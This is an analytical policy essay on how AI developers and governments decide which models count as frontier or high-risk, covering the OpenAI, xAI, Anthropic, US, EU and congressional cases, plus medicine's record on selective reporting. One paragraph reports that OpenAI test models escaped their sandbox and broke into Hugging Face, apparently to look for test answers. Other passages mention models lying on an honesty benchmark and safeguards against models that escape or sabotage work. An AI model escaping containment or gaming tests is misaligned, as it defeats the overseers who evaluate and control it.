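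A Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

The timing supports that inference but doesn't prove it. Some of the higher score could have come from giving the older model more thinking time. But Google's framework calls for a new assessment after any material improvement, and a rise from 31% to 85% is material whatever the cause. The cause would matter under the law's compute threshold, because if Deep Think was the older model with more thinking time, its training compute hadn't changed and the law wouldn't treat it as new.

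Outsiders find it even harder to track models that only the developer can use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this. The law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Because of this gap, the law wouldn't have required a report even from a developer that readily accepted the frontier label.

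OpenAI did disclose the incident after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also warned the public, before Astra's release, that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing a new version of the framework while its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard for when it could resume.

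### Exceptions to a written rule

xAI's finished framework, from August 2025, contained an unusually clear limit. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK, xAI would not deploy it. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

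One can reasonably argue that people rely less on a coding model for honest answers to general questions, but if xAI wanted an exception for coding models, it could have written one into the framework the week before. Gallagher also argues that losing control of a model is a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. The dispute arose because the framework set a precise number without a precise rule about which models it applied to.

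xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. If the test had 1,000 independent questions, chance alone would typically shift a score near 50% by about 1.6 points, so an outsider couldn't be confident that the true rate was below the line.

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also involved the law. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026, and everyone agreed that it was frontier. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier launch. OpenAI didn't have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the preset thresholds on all three hacking benchmarks. On one of them, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

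OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in hacking ability. These are meant to stop a model that tries to escape or sabotage the company's work, rather than a person who misuses it. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

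The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction, and OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated it.

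Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI some support. It has one column for risks and another for safeguards, and in the risk column, the danger from a misaligned model arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A natural reading is that the safeguard responds to that danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical review from 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High hacking ability but added "probably", so there was some doubt about the requirement before anyone had a stake in the answer.

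However, the safeguard column doesn't mention autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomous ability among the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. This suggests that low autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement. OpenAI would then have to make that argument in writing, with evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge whether it was good enough. OpenAI instead used low autonomy as a reason the requirement didn't apply. The critics therefore have the better reading, though the clause isn't as clear as they suggest.

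OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it hadn't seen evidence of that ability. It admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote in the card that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. But the security company Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, as it did with hacking, it would probably have needed the safeguards under either reading of the clause.

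California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too small to deter a company valued at $730 billion. Lowering the compute threshold or changing the comparison set wouldn't have helped in this case, since the law already covered the model.

### Anthropic's factor of two

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its policy. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

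*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the report's figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

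If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, as in the earlier example, a factor of two means 81-fold growth and a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold. Nobody can estimate what would have happened without AI accurately enough to tell those apart. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which was the most useful part.

The public statement also covered only the current speed of research, not what Anthropic expected, and the test counts expected progress as well as observed progress. If Anthropic already expected in August that its next models would push it past two, it had met the threshold then, whatever its speed at the time.

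METR published its review on 5 November together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR share METR's main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

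At the start of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models.

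An earlier disagreement concerned Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

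### Evasion or honest ambiguity

A company's explanation of how it reads a rule may not show whether it chose that reading in good faith or because it was convenient. It helps to ask whether the company benefited from that reading, and whether the rule's wording supported it before the company needed it.

| Case | Device | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | The label "frontier" | Honest ambiguity |
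| GPT-4.1 | The label "frontier" | Can't tell from outside |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Release stage | Mild evasion, by postponing the report |
| Grok 4 | None; xAI published late | A missing report, not a dispute about scope |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Release stage, as an update to an older model | Can't tell from outside |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Reading of a clause | Evasion |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Reading of a clause | Real ambiguity, but motive unclear |
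| Anthropic's August report | Choice of evidence | Understatement, but motive unclear |

GPT-4.5 is the easiest case to excuse, because OpenAI published the tests and the label gave it no exemption. Grok Code Fast 1 is the hardest to excuse, because xAI made an exception to a limit it had published a week earlier. Google also clearly benefited from calling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, since it could release the model to the public before publishing its usual report. The evasion was mild because the report came within weeks.

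A few internal records could settle most of the unclear cases. For GPT-4.1, outsiders would need the results of any dangerous-capability tests and OpenAI's reasons for leaving the model out. For Deep Think, Google could state which model it ran on and when the company did the additional evaluations. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the most useful document would show how OpenAI interpreted the clause before it knew that a model had reached High. If that interpretation matched the one OpenAI gave later, its explanation would be much more believable.

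Anthropic has already shown such records to an outsider, METR. It gave METR a private report that contradicted the impression left by the public one, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to hide the difference from everyone. But the public did not learn until November what Anthropic had written privately in August.

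## When a government designates the model

In most of these disputes, the developer applied a rule to its own model, and outsiders could only argue with the result. A government can instead decide which models qualify. The United States has set up a voluntary, mostly secret procedure for this, and the European Union has set up a binding one with public rules.

### The American order, step by step

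In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a system for "covered frontier models". Section 3 describes how it should work.

The agencies first develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced hacking ability and determine the score or level at which a model counts as covered. A model therefore qualifies by its own hacking ability, and it stays covered even if a rival releases a better one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes covered models in the Seoul wording, but the order doesn't compare them with other models.

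The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model qualifies. Right after the passage on the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult CISA and the president's cyber and science advisers. Read strictly, that phrase covers only where the threshold lies. A later passage has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, and names no official. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director has the power both to set the threshold and to decide which models meet it, which is probably what the White House meant.

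The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets;
- help the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which comes before any public release. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public might wait until April or later. Designation therefore also affects who gets a powerful hacking tool first. In the same order, the White House tells Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models for their own defence.

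Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This provision limits only Section 3, so it doesn't stop the government from restricting a model under another law. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court and has no procedure for developers to appeal a designation. Outsiders can't ask the NSA to look at a model that nobody has submitted.

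### What is known of the framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Two days later an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August the administration went through the framework with staff from leading technology companies.

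Most of what the public knows about the framework's scope comes from three unnamed people who spoke to POLITICO. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework focuses on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

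If that is right, the exemption is odd. Open models were less capable than the best American models in August, so a threshold based on hacking ability would have left them out anyway. The exemption matters only once an open model crosses the threshold, which is when early access would be most useful, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The exemption may exist because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to send them to the NSA. But that doesn't explain exempting American open models, and the order makes no exception for open models.

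Several groups have tried to get the framework published. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and two White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records (Protect Democracy 2026, *Complaint*). According to TechRadar, the group wants the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the rules on access to models, along with an order to stop the agencies withholding records that aren't classified. In October, two Democratic senators asked what influence the industry had had on the framework, in a letter seen by Gold (2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

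The Trump administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but by the start of November it had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early December, there was no sign that the administration had published the framework or named any model the NSA had designated.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The order gives the centre no formal say over which models are covered. But if the White House can informally direct one group of government testers, outsiders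 have less reason to assume that others are free from pressure.

### How voluntary the system is

The government restricted two models before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

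People with quite different politics came to similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as the start of an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary. The action apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), and it involved no formal test or agreed threshold.

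The evidence that companies feel compelled is fairly strong but indirect. OpenAI wanted an open launch, and its chief executive called the limited one "bad news", so the company would presumably have refused if it could have done so without consequences. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Still, a company might agree to a 12-day delay because it shares the government's concern or sells to the government. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

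The legal basis for a compulsory system is weaker than these events suggest. As Just Security pointed out, the administration would have needed existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress to require licences, and the order invokes no such authority. A developer could therefore challenge a compulsory scheme in court with some hope of winning, but it would have to fight the government while its model stayed off the market.

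Nobody had designated the model under the order in either case, because the threshold didn't exist yet. Critics of the secret framework sometimes confuse these cases with designations under it. Even a classified written threshold would give officials less freedom than they had in June, if they considered themselves bound by it. But outsiders can't tell whether officials do, because the threshold and the designations are secret.

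### The European procedure

The EU's AI Act leaves the first step to the developer. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold matches the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computation in advance, the notice will often be due before training ends.

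Along with the notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's guidelines, this depends largely on the model's capabilities, which the developer can document with evidence such as benchmark results. For example, the developer of the mid-sized model from the discussion of compute could submit scores well below those of the leading models. If the Commission finds that the argument is not sufficiently supported, the model keeps its status.

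This again requires choosing how to compare models, including which benchmarks and rivals to use. The developer still makes these choices first, but it must justify them to an official who can reject its argument, and the model counts as a systemic risk if the evidence is poor. By contrast, OpenAI didn't have to persuade anyone when it decided that GPT-4.1 wasn't frontier.

The word "exceptionally" may become hard to apply because training runs keep getting larger. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, a large share of the models above it will eventually be well behind the leading ones, and their developers will have legitimate grounds for an exception.

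The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, even one below the compute threshold. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use the model. A model's market reach counts as high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can designate a model for having "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a widely used model might qualify even if it isn't among the very best and wouldn't be identified by a compute threshold or a hacking test.

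A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel can't designate a model itself, but it can ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. An alert is probably the most realistic route to designation for a small distilled model with surprising abilities, since its developer has no compute figure to report.

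A developer that objects to a designation can challenge it in the EU's courts. After six months, the developer can also ask the Commission to reassess the designation if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far, there appears to be no public record of a successful rebuttal or of a designation on the Commission's own initiative. For designations, this is fairly good evidence that none has been made, because a designated model should appear on the list. It is weaker evidence for rebuttals, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish them and a model that won an exception would not be on the list.

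Developers may also not want to contest the classification. A company that has just advertised its new model as among the best in the world would have to send the Commission evidence that it isn't. Companies with large but unremarkable models are the most likely to try, but they may decide that complying is easier than arguing.

### Whether the threshold should be secret

The best reason for secrecy is that developers can train for a test they have seen. A public test tends to end up in the training data even when nobody intends to cheat. OpenAI suspected that something like this had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. A good hacking test may also contain working attacks on real software, and publishing those would help the attackers the system is meant to stop.

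These are strong arguments for keeping the test questions secret, but weaker ones for hiding the threshold. OpenAI has published its own definition of Critical hacking ability in words, without revealing any attacks. The NSA could similarly describe what a covered model can do while keeping the tasks and the pass mark secret. An attacker would learn very little from the description.

Under a voluntary scheme, a secret threshold for designation is useful mainly against a developer that feels obliged to take part but wants to avoid the label. Such a developer could keep its model just below the threshold if it knew where the threshold was. A developer that feels no obligation to take part can avoid designation by not submitting its model.

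Even then, a company that submits many models will gradually learn the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is between 0 and 100, and a developer can predict roughly how each version of a model will score. It first submits a version it expects to score 50. If the answer is "not covered", the pass mark must be higher, so it next tries one at 75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers locate the pass mark to within one point. Real developers can't predict their scores on a classified test that well and would need far more submissions, but the leading ones will still learn much faster than a company submitting its first model.

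Neither argument justifies secrecy about the rest of the framework. Nobody can train a model to exploit the rules for choosing trusted partners, and a list of covered models would reveal no attack methods. The order describes the benchmarking, but not the framework, as classified. Keeping the whole framework secret therefore goes further than the order requires.

Because the European threshold is public, a developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and be sure that the presumption won't apply. But the Commission can still designate the model, so the developer can't be sure of avoiding the duties. Combining a public rule with a power to add models discourages gaming about as well as a secret threshold would, and keeps the rule visible to everyone else. The deterrent depends on the Commission being willing to use this power, which it hasn't yet shown.

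### Who checks the NSA, and who benefits

The Federation of American Scientists' main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark has a flaw, nobody outside the NSA has the access and expertise to catch it. This would be a problem even if everyone at the NSA acted in good faith, because people who design a test often have trouble seeing what it misses.

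The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are laboratories that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

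This would add some time and cost, which the federation considers manageable. A bigger weakness is that the centres depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They are independent of the companies but much less independent of the NSA, whose work they would check. They could find technical mistakes in a benchmark, which alone would make the proposal worthwhile, but they would be less likely to expose a designation made for political reasons.

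The federation also wants the government's standards institute, NIST, to publish criteria for trusted partners. This seems easier to achieve, since it involves no classified tests. Without such criteria, according to the Center for American Progress, an administration could, for example, secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. No published rule would prevent this, though there is no evidence that anyone has done it.

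Another objection, which Stan reports from the coalition that wrote to the White House in September, is that secrecy helps the largest companies. Those companies attended the August preview, but the government generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around a 30-day review and prepare the necessary security, while a competitor that hasn't seen them may not know whether its model qualifies until the model is nearly finished.

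The big companies also face a drawback, because their models are the most likely to be covered and a month's delay matters when the leading models are so close together. A small developer whose models never reach the threshold avoids that delay. The unfairness falls mostly on a company that is catching up and about to submit its first covered model. Publishing the framework's terms would remove most of that company's disadvantage without revealing any part of the test.

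### The bills before Congress

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would write a public rule into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

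The bill defines a frontier model much as California does, with the same compute threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that duties increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The revenue requirement for a large developer is much lower than California's, so many well-funded start-ups that are exempt from California's strictest duties count as large under the bill.

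The developer would still apply the compute rule to its own models. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could only raise the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tells this official to set it at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, which the under secretary could not do. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, by the first review, due after two years, developers would need only an eighth of the compute to reach the same abilities.

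| | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the line | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Legislators; the Commission can amend it | Congress; an under secretary can raise it |
| Who applies it | The NSA's director, on the usual reading | The developer first, then the Commission | The developer |
| How a developer can object | No procedure in the order | Rebuttal, reassessment or the EU's courts | A hearing and court review of emergency orders |
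| What the public can see | The order, but not the framework | The rule and a list of models | The rule, reports on models and a list of large developers |

The bill would also give the secretary of commerce a clear power to suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the government would find it harder to repeat what it did to Anthropic in June.

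This power covers only frontier models, so the compute line would matter even in an emergency. If a small distilled model turned out to be able to help with a biological weapon, the secretary couldn't use the emergency procedure against it. The bill would be better with something like the European power to designate a model below the line.

Anthropic's draft bill, which POLITICO published on 16 October, would leave the final decision on stopping a model to a judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would have to meet the same minimum of casualties or damage as in California's law and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could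 suspend a model.

The draft would also rely on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that the evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have the under secretary license the evaluators of very large developers and revoke the licences of those that lost their independence. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws.

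A judge would be a better safeguard than a cabinet secretary against an administration that wanted to punish a particular company, and Anthropic's worry about that is understandable. But the government would have to win its case before it could act, and a dangerous model might stay in use in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the secretary act first but requires a justification soon afterwards. If the risk really is imminent, the Act's approach seems better, as long as the hearing is as quick as the bill says it should be.

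## What medicine learned about selective reporting

Drug companies, like AI developers, run many of the tests on their own products and have a lot of say over which results the public sees. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how this affects the evidence. Their best studies compare journal articles with the trial plans that someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an ethics committee, received before anyone knew the results. The comparison shows what went unreported.

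Selective reporting means choosing which studies, measurements or comparisons to publish based on their results. A drug company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, or publish it but emphasise a different measurement from the one it had planned. It can also set up a comparison that makes a rival drug look worse than it is, which is harder to catch because the company does it before there are any results to hide.

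### Unpublished trials

To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to rely on, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data so that FDA statisticians can check the analysis. The FDA therefore sees failed trials as well as successful ones, while most doctors see only what journals publish.

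*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published trial results. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
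| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so journals weren't simply leaving out small studies.

Selective publication made the drugs look better than they were. Effect size is the difference in average scores between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by how much patients' scores vary. It was 0.31 across all the FDA's trials but 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit.

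Turner and colleagues couldn't tell who was responsible. Companies may not have submitted the disappointing trials, or journals may have rejected them.

A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Journals accurately reported the results of seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

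That is a clear but uneven improvement. Six of the newer trials were never published, and five of those tested a single drug, vilazodone. Every trial of the two newest drugs was published with its true result. The sample has only four drugs, so one company's habits can change the average a lot, but the follow-up also cites five other studies that mostly point to better reporting.

### Switched outcomes

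Most trials measure many things, such as symptoms, side effects and time in hospital, often on several dates. Before starting, researchers are supposed to name one or a few of these as primary outcomes, the results they will use to judge the treatment.

By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one outcome. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will significantly favour the drug is about 40% (1 − 0.975^20). Real outcomes tend to be related, which lowers the figure, but researchers who can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results still have a good chance of finding something to report.

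*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) used the files of Danish ethics committees to compare the plans for 102 trials with the articles that followed. The trials had a median of 20 outcomes measuring whether the treatment worked, plus others measuring harm.

For 82 of the trials, the plan or the article stated a primary outcome. In 51 of the 82 (62%), the plan and the article had major differences in their primary outcomes. Articles demoted the planned primary outcome to a lesser one (26 trials), left it out (20), promoted a lesser outcome to primary (12), or introduced a primary outcome that the plan had not mentioned (11). A trial could fall into more than one of these groups. None of the articles disclosed the change.

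The 62% figure is the rate at which the safeguard failed, whether or not anybody cheated. The changes favoured statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed or impossible to classify in the other 21. Some researchers may have had good reasons for the changes, such as an outcome that turned out to be too difficult to measure.

There is better evidence of bias in which outcomes the articles reported in full. For measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times higher if the result was statistically significant. That would be the case if, for example, articles fully reported 71% of significant results and 50% of the others. For measures of harm, the odds were 4.7 times higher, but that estimate is based on only 18 trials.

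Chan and colleagues also asked researchers whether they had unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said they had none, although their own plans and articles showed that all 42 did. They may have forgotten or misunderstood the question, but relying on their answers would have been a mistake.

Researchers can also change the analysis while keeping the same outcome measure. Two of the newer antidepressant trials, both of desvenlafaxine, failed by the FDA's standard. They appeared in print only in a single article, which combined them and used a different method from the planned one to handle dropouts. The combined result was significant, but it wasn't when Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the results the FDA had reported. The article included the separate, non-significant results, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

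### How editors responded to corrections

By 2015, many medical journals had endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which let researchers change a trial's planned outcomes after it starts if they disclose and explain the change in the article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five leading journals followed these guidelines. They compared the articles for all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plan or registry entry from before each trial began. When they found an undeclared difference, they sent the journal a correction letter.

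| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter, and the journals published 23 of those letters. Only the *BMJ* issued a formal correction, for one trial's outcomes.

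The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although CONSORT listed it as an endorser. It also said it lacked the space to report every planned outcome. Space can't be the whole explanation, because the articles in the five journals added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them. The *New England Journal* also argued that interested readers could compare the article with the plan themselves, a task that took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

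*Annals* preferred to check articles against trial plans because it thought registry entries were often vague or out of date. But none of its five trials had a publicly available plan from before the trial. One article said that the plan was available on request. When Goldacre and colleagues asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that the plan was confidential, and *Annals* then corrected the statement.

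The *Annals* editors had some grounds for arguing that the discrepancies they had reviewed didn't affect how the trials should be interpreted. Goldacre and colleagues counted every undeclared difference and deliberately didn't judge whether it mattered, so the 87% includes trivial cases. It is more worrying that 13 of the 67 trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether.

This account of who was right comes from Goldacre and colleagues, who were a party to the dispute. But they published their working for every trial, so anyone could check it for mistakes. They learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies. They also added two outcomes to their own study after it began and disclosed this in the article. CONSORT requires only that such changes be disclosed.

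### Chosen comparators

A company can publish every trial, report every outcome as planned and still make its drug look better than a rival's by choosing how to compare the two drugs.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs directly with each other. They replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two physicians who didn't know who had paid for the trials then rated which drug came out better. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 trials (90%).

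Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company funded the trial. Two drugs can't each be better than the other on a single measure with each at one fixed dose, but each trial can still be accurate about what it tested. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and each improves patients' scores by 20 points at its best dose but only 15 at a dose that is too low. If each company tests its own drug at the best dose and the rival at the low one, each will accurately report that its own drug won by five points.

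The real trials offered several ways to do this:

- **Dose.** Research from the mid-1990s put the best daily dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while some other trials allowed up to 12. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20.
- **Speed.** Doctors have to increase risperidone gradually but can start olanzapine at full strength. A short trial may therefore favour olanzapine.
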